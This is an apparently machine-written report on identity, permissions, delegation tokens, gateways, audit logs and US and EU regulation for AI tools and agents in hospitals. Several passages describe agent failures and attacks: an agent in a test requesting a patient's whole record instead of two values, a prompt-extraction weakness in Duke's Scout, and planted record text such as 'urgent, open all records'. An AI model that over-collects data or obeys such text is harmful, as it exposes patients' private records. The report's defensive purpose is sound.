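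A proven identity also doesn't make a tool safe, because a faulty or hijacked tool still has valid credentials. Authentication can help the hospital identify which tool to switch off, but it can't detect the fault or the hijacking.

### Storing, replacing and withdrawing keys

dcm4che's archive reads its private key from a file on the server. This is simple, but anyone who copies the file and can unlock it can pose as the archive from another machine. A hardware security module is safer because it signs data without releasing the key. An intruder who takes over the tool can still use the module for as long as they stay in the system, but they can't take the key with them. Vendors shouldn't include a key in the installation package, since every customer would then have the same one. NEMA also warns developers not to copy passwords or tokens from DICOM connections into audit logs.

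To replace a FHIR key without interrupting the service, the vendor publishes the new public key beside the old one, starts signing with the new key and then removes the old one. But a hospital's server may store a copy of the page listing the keys for as long as the page allows. If the limit is a day, a stolen key could keep working for up to a day after the vendor removes it. In an emergency, the hospital should disable the tool's client ID on its own server. The tool then can't get new tokens, and its existing tokens should expire within five minutes.

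Withdrawing a tool's access completely is hard because each system keeps its own list of accepted credentials. The archive, the router and the interface engine may all accept the pulmonary-embolism tool's certificate, while the FHIR server has a separate entry for its client ID. If a hospital ends a contract and disables only the client ID, the vendor's machine may still be able to file DICOM results. The hospital needs a register of each tool's credentials that shows where the tool uses them and when they expire.

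Under HL7's requirements for TEFCA, a server that replaces a program's client ID must disable the old ID but preserve it, so that people can still match log entries to the program. A hospital may need this information years after it retires an AI tool, for example if a patient questions a diagnosis.

If only one version of the model is faulty, the hospital can ask the vendor to restore the previous one. The hospital should block the tool's identity until the vendor confirms the change, because the faulty model could otherwise keep using the old credentials.

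### When a certificate expires

Automatic renewal removes most of the risk that an expired certificate will cut off an AI tool. A program on the tool's server requests a new certificate well before the old one expires and installs it without anyone's help.

The archive also has to accept the new certificate. If it uses the stricter approach of listing individual certificates, someone may have to update the list at each renewal, which makes an interruption more likely. A compromise is to use a separate CA for AI tools and have the archive check the name in the certificate, because the name stays the same after renewal. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for automatic renewal that suited a PACS, so a hospital should test the whole renewal process with its own archive.

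Certificate renewal can fail without anyone noticing. A separate monitoring system should check the certificate the tool presents, since the tool may still be using an old one after the new file arrives. The monitoring system should also track the certificate authority's own certificate, because if it expires, every tool that depends on it may lose its connection at once.

The hospital also needs a fallback for when the secure connection fails. For the pulmonary-embolism tool, radiologists read scans in the usual order, with a clear notice on their screens that the tool is offline. The fallback should not be an unencrypted connection, because an intruder could then force the systems to use it by disrupting the secure one. The hospital can rehearse the fallback by disconnecting the tool at a quiet time and checking that the notice appears.

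Scanners' connections matter more than those of AI tools, so a hospital can require certificates from its AI tools first, and from scanners only after it has renewed the tools' certificates several times without trouble.

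## How should an AI tool's permissions be limited and recorded?

Once a hospital knows which program is connecting, it has to decide what that program may do. Hospitals base staff permissions mostly on job. Job is a poor guide for AI tools, because two tools that do similar work may need different data, and one agent may work for fifty doctors in a day.

### Roles, attributes and tasks

Role-based access control attaches permissions to a role, such as nurse or radiologist, and gives them to everyone who holds it. It is easy to run because a new radiologist gets the right access on the first day. But a role called "imaging AI" would give a fracture tool and a pulmonary-embolism tool the same permissions. A separate role for each tool avoids this, though a role doesn't normally specify which patients' records the tool may see. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) adds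 that administrators define the roles, which makes it hard to respect individual patients' wishes at scale.

Roles work better for deciding which staff may use a tool. Duke University Health System in North Carolina has a language-model agent called Scout, which searches a patient's record and answers questions with links to the sources. Yeh, Gao and colleagues report in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) that Duke opened Scout that July to 8,306 accounts of doctors and other practitioners, such as physician assistants, who first had to complete a short course. The rollout did not include registered nurses, although some already used Scout through earlier trials.

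Attribute-based access control grants or refuses each request based on facts such as the patient, the purpose and the time. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives a hospital example. A nurse may read an assigned patient's record if the system has verified the nurse's login and the nurse has a treatment relationship with the patient. The system must log the access. If either condition is false and no other rule applies, the system refuses the request.

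Such rules depend on accurate, current data. If the duty roster is a day old, the system may refuse a nurse who is on duty and admit one who isn't. Rules can also interact in unexpected ways. In an example from *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, a patient tries to block outside specialists from seeing the record by naming a department. The block may have no effect, because it matches the wrong attribute or another rule overrides it, and the patient may never find out. The paper therefore proposes checking for conflicts when someone saves a rule, rather than when a request arrives.

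Task-based access grants permission for a single piece of work. In Scout, each task belongs to one user and one patient's record. A token that covers one patient and expires within minutes can have the same effect. *SMART Permission Tickets*, a draft that its developers hope to bring to HL7, extends the idea across organisations. A program presents a signed ticket to each hospital and receives a local token. The ticket helps the hospital choose which of its own policies to apply, but can't override them.

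Task-based access is the most restrictive of these designs, but it suits a tool with one fixed job better than an agent that answers open-ended questions. A hospital can combine the designs, using roles to decide who may open a tool and task tokens to decide which patient's records the tool may read.

### Acting for a clinician

Suppose a doctor asks an agent why a patient is breathless, and the agent uses the doctor's token for every request. On the FHIR server, it looks as if the doctor is opening dozens of records within seconds. This is impersonation, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often work this way. The alternative is delegation, in which each request identifies both the doctor and the agent.

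OAuth's method for this is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*. In a hospital, it could work like this:

1. The doctor logs in to the agent's application, which receives a token for the doctor.
2. The agent sends this token to the authorization server, along with a token that proves its own identity. It also names the server it wants to reach and the scopes it wants.
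3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for this doctor. The doctor's token can name an approved agent in a field called `may_act`.
4. The authorization server issues a new token that identifies both.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.hospital.example",
  "aud": "https://fhir.hospital.example",
  "sub": "dr.ortiz",
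  "act": { "sub": "record-agent" },
  "patient": "123",
  "scope": "patient/Observation.rs patient/DocumentReference.rs",
  "iat": 1796481000,
  "exp": 1796481300
}
```

The `sub` field names the doctor, and `act` names the agent acting for the doctor. The token works only at the server named in `aud`, and it expires 300 seconds after the authorization server issues it. The scopes cover test results and documents for patient 123. The `patient` field is not part of RFC 8693, so the hospital would have to add it and set up its FHIR server to enforce it.

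The FHIR server should allow an action only if both the doctor and the agent have permission for it. If the doctor may read psychiatric notes but the hospital hasn't approved the agent for them, the server should not release them to the agent. RFC 8693 provides the fields for such a rule but leaves each organisation to define it.

Token exchange can still produce impersonation. The agent's proof of its own identity is optional, and without it the new token identifies only the doctor. A hospital should therefore check that the tokens its server issues identify both the agent and the doctor. It should also keep them short-lived, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the doctor's token and the agent's. If the hospital cancels the doctor's token, the agent's may still work until it expires. One sample token in the standard lasts 60 seconds.

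Agents can also pass work to other agents. For example, the record agent might send a medication list to a drug-checking agent to check for interactions. The new token lists the drug-checking agent as the current actor and the record agent as an earlier one. Jones and colleagues require servers to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. If the hospital has barred the record agent from psychiatric notes, the FHIR server won't apply that restriction to the drug-checking agent, so the authorization server has to limit the new token's scopes to match.

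Products may also record the agent's identity in different ways. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) notes that existing standards don't define a consistent way to represent delegation across token types. A hospital with agents from several vendors has to check that its servers can read every agent's tokens.

### When there is no clinician to act for

Delegation makes sense only if someone asked for the work. A tool that checks scans for pulmonary embolism may start automatically when a scan arrives. If the hospital ran it under the name of the ordering doctor or the radiologist on call, the log would falsely show that this person had asked for the work, and the tool might gain that person's access. The tool should act under its own identity, with its own narrow permissions.

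*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway that handles both cases. It connects a large company's AI agents to dozens of internal MCP servers. An automated job can use a service account but can never get a token for a user. Without that rule, a mistake in the settings could give an overnight job an employee's access to mail or files.

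In a third arrangement, a person asks for the work but the system behind the tool accepts only a service account, as an old laboratory database might. The gateway then checks that the person may use that account before it attaches the account's credential, and it logs both identities. Without this check, anyone who could reach the tool could do everything the account can.

Some clinical tools work both with and without a user. A service might prepare summaries overnight for the next day's appointments, then answer doctors' questions during the day. For the overnight work, it needs its own identity, with access limited to patients who have appointments the next day. For each daytime question, it needs a delegated token.

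When a background program requests records from another organisation, it may need to identify who wants them. HL7's guide to automatic registration lets the program supply the name of the human or non-human requestor, along with a role and a purpose. The network that the organisations belong to sets the allowed roles and purposes. The program fills in these details itself, so the hospital that holds the records relies on the requesting organisation's honesty.

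### The pulmonary-embolism tool's permissions

The table lists all of the fictional tool's permissions. In this example, a router sends the scans and checks the results, and the tool reads the doctor's order from the FHIR server.

| Data | Operation | Condition | Token lifetime | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relevant chest CT series | Receive a copy; no searching or retrieving | The examination matches the router's rules | No token; the tool presents a certificate on each connection | Tool, accession number, series sent, time |
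| The order for that scan | Read by identifier; no searching | The router sent the scan to the tool within the past hour | Five minutes | Tool, order, patient, allowed or refused |
| The result for that scan | Add one structured report with marked images, labelled as unverified; no changing or deleting | The router sent the scan within the past hour and has no result for it yet | No token; a separate certificate for writing | Tool, model version, accession number, finding, accepted or refused |
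| The scan's reading priority | Raise it once; never lower it | The router has accepted a positive result for the scan | No token; the certificate for writing | Tool, accession number, old and new priority |
| Anything else | None | None | None | The refused request, with an alert |

The tool can't lower a scan's priority, because a false negative would then push a patient with a clot down the queue. The hospital gives up some efficiency as a result, since a scan keeps its normal place even when the tool rates it as clear with high confidence.

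The one-hour limit is an assumption. If the tool sometimes has a two-hour backlog, the router would reject genuine results. The hospital should therefore base the limit on measured processing times.

The order is the hardest row to enforce. A FHIR server has no record of which scans a router has sent, so the hospital would have to build that link. It may be simpler for the router to send the reason for the examination with the scan. The tool would then need no access to the FHIR server.

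To see what the limits achieve, suppose an intruder copies the private key the tool uses to request tokens, and the hospital disables the key 24 hours later. The hospital holds records for 500,000 patients and sends the tool 48 chest CTs a day.

| | Wildcard grant (`system/*.cruds`) | Permissions in the table |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder can read | Every type of record for 500,000 patients | About 48 orders, if the intruder can learn their identifiers |
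| What the intruder can change or delete | The same records | Nothing |
| Can the intruder look up a particular person? | Yes | No |

A short token lifetime helps in neither case, because the stolen key can get new tokens.

Theft of the certificate for writing is more dangerous because an intruder could use it to file false results for that day's scans. But the router accepts only one result per scan, so it would refuse whichever of the false and genuine results arrived second, giving staff a reason to investigate. If the intruder takes over the tool itself, no second result arrives, and the permissions give no warning.

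### Writing to the record

The pulmonary-embolism tool's results go into the archive as unverified, and a radiologist reads every scan, so no one has to approve each result separately. An agent that proposes prescriptions or adds to notes needs stronger controls because other staff may act on what it writes.

One control is to store the agent's work as a draft that has no effect until a clinician accepts it. Health Samurai describes an open-source proxy, HealthClaw Guardrails, that splits each write into two steps. The agent first proposes an entry, which the proxy checks and previews. To save the entry, the agent needs a second, short-lived credential and a person's confirmation. The credential alone won't stop an intruder who controls the agent, since the intruder can request it too. It does prevent accidental writes by an agent that should only be reading, and it makes every write easy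 to find in the log.

A person's confirmation has to come through a channel the agent can't access. An earlier version of the proxy accepted a line in the request as proof that a person had agreed, but the agent could have added that line itself. The developers removed this method for actions such as phone calls and text messages. According to Health Samurai, the developers still use it for clinical entries and acknowledge that it doesn't prove a human acted.

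*AI Identity* (2026) describes a stronger method, in which the agent asks the hospital's login system for permission and that system sends a prompt to a device the clinician has already registered, such as their phone. If the clinician approves, the login system gives the agent a token. Because the agent never handles the approval, it can't forge one.

An approval should cover one exact action. If a doctor approves 5 mg of a drug, the agent shouldn't be able to use the same approval for 50 mg. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a system that ties each approval to a specific call and uses it up before the call runs. If the agent edits the call's content after approval, it needs a new approval.

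Even an exact approval can go out of date. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that when a delayed action finally runs, the conditions under which someone approved it may no longer hold. For example, a doctor might approve a potassium supplement at nine, and a new blood test might show high potassium at ten. If the order is still waiting at eleven, the system should request approval again.

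None of this helps if clinicians approve by habit. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues note that their system can verify that an approval exists but not that the reviewer judged well. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe ChatEHR, Stanford's record-reading assistant, in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported statements per summary they checked. They warn that users may stop verifying the output as they get used to it, and suggest monitoring how often users open the source documents.

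Careful readers can also miss some errors. While testing a discharge summary at Duke, clinicians found that Scout sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The result looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the mistake. Duke instructed Scout to copy medication details word for word and never calculate a dose, rather than relying on more careful reviewing.

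A hospital can make staff less likely to approve an AI tool's requests out of habit by requiring approval only for orders and changes to the record. The approval screen should show the exact change beside the evidence for it, because a one-line summary makes it easy to approve a request without checking it.

### Where to enforce the rules

A hospital can check an agent's request at the FHIR server, at a gateway between the agent and the hospital's systems, or in the agent's own software before each call.

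| Place | What it has to go on | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIR server | The token and the requested record | Limits every program, whatever route the request takes | It can't tell whether the task needs the record |
| Gateway | The user, the agent and each tool call | Blocks tools, removes fields, holds writes for approval and keeps one log | An agent that can reach the server directly avoids it |
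| Check before each call | The user's question and the agent's earlier steps | Judges whether a call fits the task | An intruder who controls the agent's software can turn it off |

In Kumar and colleagues' approach, the gateway controls who may use a tool, and the system behind it that holds the data controls which records that person may see. This keeps the gateway simple because it doesn't need a copy of every patient's access rules.

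Checking only the doctor's rights leaves a gap, because a doctor may be entitled to data that the task doesn't require. In a test from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had to report two blood values from a hospital system. It could request just those two fields or the whole record, and it requested the whole record, which included the patient's national identity number and home address. A server that checked only the doctor's rights would have allowed this. A gateway could remove the extra fields before they reached the model.

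HealthClaw replaces names with initials and reduces dates of birth to the year. It also rejects search filters it doesn't recognise. If a server ignored a misspelled filter, a search for one patient's results could return many patients' results.

A gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it. HealthClaw hides the FHIR server's address from the agent, but an address is hard to keep secret, so the hospital should also set up the FHIR server to refuse the agent's requests unless they come through the gateway. The gateway then becomes a valuable target, like an interface engine, because it holds credentials for many systems.

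### What ChatEHR and Scout show

Stanford's ChatEHR is one of the best-documented clinical gateways in daily use. Stanford opened its chat interface to about 7,000 practitioners in September 2025. By the time Shah and colleagues wrote about it, 1,075 had completed the training and become routine users, and they had held 23,000 sessions.

Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes a platform that sends all language model requests through a Stanford-run gateway, which handles authorization, logging and monitoring for models from different companies. A separate integration service connects the platform to the EHR, and the platform reads records through FHIR. When a doctor opens the chat, the platform gets the doctor's credentials and the current patient selection from the EHR.

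The gateway therefore controls which models receive data. The integration service and the EHR control which data the platform can get, so a hospital that copied only the gateway would have one log of everything it sent to AI companies but no new limit on the records its tools could read.

ChatEHR also has seven automations, for tasks such as screening patients for hospice care or surgical infections. These run on groups of records, either on a schedule or after an event, so they can't always inherit a doctor's access. Stanford HAI doesn't describe the identity the automations use, the scopes and token lifetimes, or any attempt to break in. Its account is therefore weak evidence that the gateway is secure, though it is good evidence that a hospital can build one and that doctors will use it.

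ChatEHR is designed to have broad access to patient records. Users can narrow the dates and types of data, but Shah and colleagues present access to the entire patient timeline as an advantage over other products. They describe a biopsy that pathologists couldn't classify after almost 70 stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which led to a definite answer. A rule limiting the tool to recent Stanford records would probably have hidden the earlier diagnosis.

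Duke has published more about security. Its information security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026, and Yeh and colleagues report that testers deliberately tried to extract data across patients and failed. The review also found weaknesses, which Duke says it fixed before the wider rollout:

- an early standalone version relied on the EHR to decide which patients a user could see and did not check this itself;
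- unusual character substitutions could make Scout reveal more of its instructions than intended;
- a single access group had more than 500 users, too many for the existing method of periodic review;
- no one could verify the audit log independently.

This account comes from the team that built Scout, and about 200 people had used Scout before the review began. Still, the account gives other hospitals a concrete list of things to test.

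Duke also removed Scout's option to search a patient's entire history, replacing it with a two-year window. The change also saves money, which makes narrower access easier to defend to a hospital's managers. A typical full-history search cost $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. However, a two-year window could miss an old diagnosis like the one in the Stanford case.

### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

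A model can judge a request that nobody anticipated, but unlike a fixed rule, it can be swayed by misleading text in a record. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for fixed rules for this reason and cite attacks that compromised both the defending model and the model it was meant to protect.

SEAgent labels each agent, tool and data source, then applies rules to how information may move between them. In tests, it blocked every attack and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. A rival design that relies on a language model for planning completed up to 34% fewer tasks and wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate ones. SEAgent's developers ran these tests themselves, and the tasks were not clinical.

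Fixed rules can't express everything a hospital wants. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) converts a medical agent's written policy into Cedar, a language for access rules. Only two of the seven privacy clauses became rules. One requires the purpose to be "patient care", and the other restricts searches that request more than 50 results. The other five, such as a clause on summarising identifiable data instead of copying it, depend on what the agent writes and would need a model to check them.

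Even the rule about purpose is weaker than it looks, because it searches for the words "patient care" in a request that the agent itself fills in. The hospital should take the purpose from a source the agent can't edit, such as the screen where the doctor opened the agent.

One reasonable approach is to use fixed rules to limit which patient and types of data the tool can access, whether it can write data, and how many records it can access. A model can then check for unnecessary requests within those limits. Lee and colleagues found that such a check almost eliminated needless access to identifying data. The model should only be able to refuse a request or pass it to a person, because if it could also grant extra access, misleading text could cause it to bypass the rules.

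Models can also help write the rules, as in the Cedar example. A person can review and test a draft rule before it takes effect, and the server then applies it without using a model.

### What to record

A hospital needs a log that lets it reconstruct what a tool did and for whom. The table shows one request by the agent investigating the breathless patient, first under the agent's own identity and then through an account that six tools share.

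| Field | Own identity | Shared account |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | record-agent | ai-service |
| Model version | 4.2, as reported by the vendor | Not recorded |
| User | dr.ortiz | Not recorded |
| Patient | 123 | 123 |
| Purpose | Treatment | Not recorded |
| Action | Searched clinical notes at 14:31:07 | Searched clinical notes at 14:31:07 |
| Outcome | Allowed; 12 notes returned | Allowed; 12 notes returned |

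The shared account's log entry proves only that a program read the notes. If patient 123 complains, the hospital can't tell from the entry whether a doctor used the program out of curiosity, an agent went beyond its task or an intruder used the account.

Separate identities can make it quick to trace what each agent did for each user. Kumar and colleagues recall a security review that required a record of everything every agent had done for every user in the previous month, and one search of the gateway's log provided it. At Duke, the log links each use of a saved prompt to its response and sources, so the hospital can find the users a defect may have affected.

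Each entry in an agent's log also needs a task number, because one question can lead to dozens of requests, and without the number an auditor can't tell which ones belong together. The log should include refused requests too, because a tool that suddenly starts requesting records outside its permissions may be faulty or compromised.

The tool shouldn't be able to edit its own log. Duke sends Scout's prompts and responses to a separate system for protected health information. Health Samurai recommends a log that accepts new entries but no changes, and omits clinical details so reviewers can read it safely. A hospital can do both by keeping a short access log in one system and the full prompts and responses in another with tighter access.

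Logging can itself cause harm. HealthClaw's developers found a bug in which a failure to write the log also cancelled the user's change, while the system reported success. In a hospital, such a bug could lead a doctor to believe that an allergy was on record when it wasn't. If the system can't write the log, it should refuse the change and show an error.

### Emergencies and wrongly blocked data

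Hospitals typically let a clinician override normal limits by declaring an emergency and justifying the access later. An agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency, even in response to text it reads. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform a decision from authority to make one, so a note that reads "urgent, open all records" is only information. The clinician should declare the emergency through their own EHR login. The agent could then receive a new token to read every type of data for that one patient for an hour, with no additional write access.

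The pulmonary-embolism tool does not need emergency access because its normal permissions already cover emergency scans. If an unconscious patient cannot be identified, the hospital assigns a temporary number, and the tool still uses the accession number to match its result to the scan.

Wrongly blocking data can also cause harm outside emergencies, especially if nobody notices. Suppose a rule stops an agent from reading a patient's penicillin allergy and the server returns an empty list. The agent may report no known allergies, and a doctor may then prescribe penicillin. The server should return an error instead, and the agent should list in its answer what it could not read. Duke found a related fault in Scout, which could answer without evidence when part of its search failed. Scout now checks for evidence immediately before every answer.

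Widening a rule can block necessary work when permissions have a limited number of uses, as Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues show. Suppose one rule lets an agent send one message to the pharmacy, and the next lets it send one to the ward. If an administrator widens the first rule to cover both, a message to the ward uses up that rule, and a later message to the pharmacy fails. The agent could also send the ward a second message, which nobody intended.

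A hospital can catch many such errors by running new rules for a few weeks without enforcing them. The system records what it would have refused, and clinicians review the list for anything a patient needed.

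## What do laws and official guidance require?

Hospitals can mostly choose whether to give an AI tool its own identity and narrow permissions. As of early December 2026, US law requires manufacturers to secure connected devices and hospitals to control access to patient data, but these duties apply to AI tools just as they do to other software. The European Union's AI Act has security requirements written for AI, though they focus more on attacks on the model than on which records it may open.

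### What US law requires of manufacturers

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties for makers of "cyber devices". FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these are devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA considers a device with a USB port able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never intended it to go online. The pulmonary-embolism tool runs on a networked server, so it would qualify.

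When the manufacturer applies to sell such a device, it must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and a list of the device's software components. It must also have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible for the most dangerous flaws. A tool that FDA cleared before the law took effect in 2023 has to meet these requirements only if a later change needs a new application. FDA can still act against older products through recalls, as it did with Intelerad's image archive.

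FDA's advice on how to meet these duties is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. The advice still matters because FDA considers security when deciding whether a device is safe and effective. In one FDA example, the software behind a nursing station's alarm lacks the encryption to resist a newly identified threat, and FDA would probably refuse clearance if the manufacturer couldn't supply adequate data.

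Much of the advice on authentication applies to the weaknesses of DICOM. FDA calls schemes that rely only on non-cryptographic handshakes "inherently weak" because anyone who works out the expected behaviour can imitate it, and checking AE titles is one such scheme. FDA prefers cryptographic authentication. If a device connects to an offsite server, as a cloud-based AI tool does, each side should prove its identity to the other in every session, and the session should have a time limit. Manufacturers should also avoid default passwords and design their products so that an intruder who takes over one device can't obtain the keys to others. A vendor that installs the same private key at every hospital doesn't meet that last recommendation.

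FDA recommends that devices follow least privilege, giving users and system functions only the access they need, and that they refuse anything the manufacturer hasn't expressly permitted. The pulmonary-embolism tool, for example, would reject scans from unknown senders. But FDA reviews the defences of the device itself. If the hospital's archive lets the tool search every patient's scans, the manufacturer may still have met all its duties, because the excess permission is on the hospital's system.

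None of these recommendations is specific to AI. In a separate January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, FDA listed threats to models, such as poisoned training data, but these threats are a different issue from what data a model may access.

FDA regards a change to an algorithm as unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's architecture and connections stay the same, and it asks for less documentation in such cases. This general rule is reasonable for the pulmonary-embolism tool, since a new model would receive the same scans and have the same permissions. But it can miss a risk particular to AI agents, because a new model may request quite different records over the same connection.

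### Tools that are not medical devices

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded administrative software, such as scheduling and billing programs, and some decision-support software from FDA's device rules. To qualify for the decision-support exclusion, a tool must support a health professional's decision and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. It also can't analyse medical images, so the pulmonary-embolism tool is a device. The app that estimates the risk of a clot from blood tests and vital signs might not be, depending on how it uses the vital signs and whether the doctor can review the basis for its estimate.

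Whether an assistant is a device depends on its intended use and on how well clinicians can check its answers. The exclusions have little to do with how much data a tool can reach, so an assistant that searches ten years of a patient's notes may fall outside the device rules, while a classifier that sees one CT series falls inside them. Section 524B protects the hospital only if the tool is a device, so the hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing whether it considers the tool a device.

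### What HIPAA requires of hospitals

The main US law on access to patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds hospitals, most other healthcare providers and insurers, and the companies that handle identifiable health data for them, called business associates. An AI vendor that receives identifiable scans from a hospital is usually a business associate, so the HIPAA Security Rule binds the vendor directly, whether or not its tool is a medical device.

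The HIPAA Security Rule covers AI tools, although it doesn't mention AI. A hospital must limit access to "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". It must also give each user, defined to include entities as well as people, a unique identifier, verify the identity of whoever seeks access, and have a way to record and examine activity.

This wording supports giving each AI tool its own account but doesn't clearly require it, because a hospital might argue that six tools sharing one service account are a single entity. The rule also doesn't require logs to show which doctor an agent was acting for or which version of a model was running. Encryption is "addressable", which means a hospital can use another measure if it documents why encryption isn't reasonable and appropriate.

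The US health department (HHS) proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule in January 2025. It would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with limited exceptions, and require hospitals to segment their networks and keep an inventory of their technology. In explaining the proposal, HHS wrote that it expected a hospital's risk analysis to cover AI tools, including how much patient data a tool can access and who receives its output.

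The proposal has since stalled. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has moved the projected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and lists the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) says the new date suggests that HHS still intends to finish the rule, while Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) cautions that such dates are planning estimates. The existing rule stays in force until HHS finishes the new one.

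### The minimum necessary rule

HIPAA's Privacy Rule requires reasonable efforts to limit the use and disclosure of identifiable health data to the minimum necessary for the purpose. A hospital that uses an AI tool to check bills, for instance, should not give the tool every patient's psychiatric notes.

The limit doesn't apply when one healthcare provider requests data from another, or discloses it to another, to treat a patient. This exemption exists because a specialist can't always know in advance which part of a patient's history will matter, and a hospital trying to comply with privacy law might withhold the page that explains the symptoms. Stanford's biopsy case, in which an old diagnosis from another institution led to the answer, shows why doctors value this freedom.

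The exemption covers disclosures to providers and requests by them, so the rule still technically applies when a hospital's own staff access records. But the hospital complies by deciding which groups of staff need which kinds of data, and it may decide that those who treat patients need the entire record. If an agent works for a treating doctor, the hospital can reasonably extend the same policy to the agent, and the law then sets almost no limit on what the agent may read about the patient being treated.

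A hospital that sends scans to an outside AI vendor can't simply rely on the treatment exemption, because a company that only supplies software is usually not a healthcare provider. The hospital's contract should hold the vendor to the hospital's own minimum necessary policy. This is a good legal reason to send the pulmonary-embolism tool only the relevant CT series, but the policy may be too broad to limit an agent's access much.

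HHS is also changing the Privacy Rule. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) reports that a final rule published on 19 November 2026 adopts many proposals from 2021 in modified form and makes it easier to share data for care coordination. One of the 2021 proposals was to exempt care coordination for individual patients from the minimum necessary rule. A hospital writing a policy for AI tools should therefore check the final wording rather than rely on older explanations.

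*HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) gives January 2027 as the new rule's effective date and July 2027 as its compliance date. The rule also cuts the time a hospital has to answer a patient's request for their own records from 30 days to 15, and defines "personal health applications" as apps that patients direct and that neither hospitals nor their business associates manage. If a patient sends records to an AI app of this kind, the hospital's permissions no longer protect that copy, and HIPAA generally doesn't either.

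### What certification requires of record-system vendors

US federal certification is one reason so many EHRs support SMART on FHIR. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), until recently also called ASTP, runs the certification program. ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* requires developers to provide a standard FHIR interface if they want to certify a product as a basic EHR. The move to SMART 2.0.0 was due on 1 January 2026, but ONC in effect gave developers until 1 March because of a lapse in government funding.

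Certification is voluntary for vendors, but most large ones seek it because hospitals need certified software to take part fully in some government programs. It binds the vendor, while the hospital chooses which permissions to grant. Even if a vendor supports every narrow scope in the standard, a hospital can still grant an AI tool `system/*.cruds`, which lets it create, read, update, delete and search every type of record. The criterion does more to guarantee access than to limit it, because its main purpose is to open records to other companies' apps.

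ONC's HTI-5 proposal would have removed the certification criteria for authentication, access control and authorization. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), ONC thought the criteria didn't match the HIPAA duties of the software's buyers and so created needless work. The argument has some force, because certifying a feature doesn't ensure that a hospital turns it on, but without the criteria vendors might not build the feature at all.

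The final HTI-5 rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 of the 60 criteria in ONC's health IT certification program and revises another seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC had originally planned to remove 34. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that ONC kept all the privacy and security requirements. Most of the changes take effect in late December, 60 days after publication.

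Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC's final rule removes an AI-specific requirement for developers of certified software to supply information about its predictive models, often called a "model card". This makes models harder for clinicians to judge but has little effect on access control, because a model card describes how a model works, not which records it can open.

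The rule also leaves the legal status of agents unsettled. The proposal included wider definitions of "access" and "use" for the rules against information blocking, which forbid unreasonable obstacles to sharing health data. Vaidya reports that the office has delayed its decisions on information blocking. If it later adopts the wider definitions, a hospital that refuses an agent's request may need to show an accepted reason, such as security.

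ONC says in the preamble to its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it wants future FHIR interfaces to "move beyond read-only interactions", and it names MCP as a newer standard that developers could combine with FHIR. These are plans, not requirements. If they become requirements, more AI tools will have a standard way to change records, and hospitals will need to separate read and write permissions more carefully than they do now.

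### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, manufacturers have general duties, as they do in the US. They must develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security. They must also specify the hardware, network and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. A hospital in the EU can therefore expect the maker of the pulmonary-embolism tool to state what network and access controls the tool requires.

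The AI Act adds requirements specific to AI, the strictest of which apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, which covers most diagnostic software. Article 15 requires such systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, attacks that extract confidential information, and inputs designed to fool the model, such as the forged CT scans in the experiment by Mirsky and colleagues.

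Article 15 binds the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025), a statement from the European Society of Radiology, explains that the hospital is normally a "deployer". Under other articles, the provider must build the system to record events automatically, and the deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Together these duties come closer to AI-specific access control than anything in US law, but they don't require the hospital to give each tool a separate identity, restrict it to one patient's record or record which doctor it is acting for.

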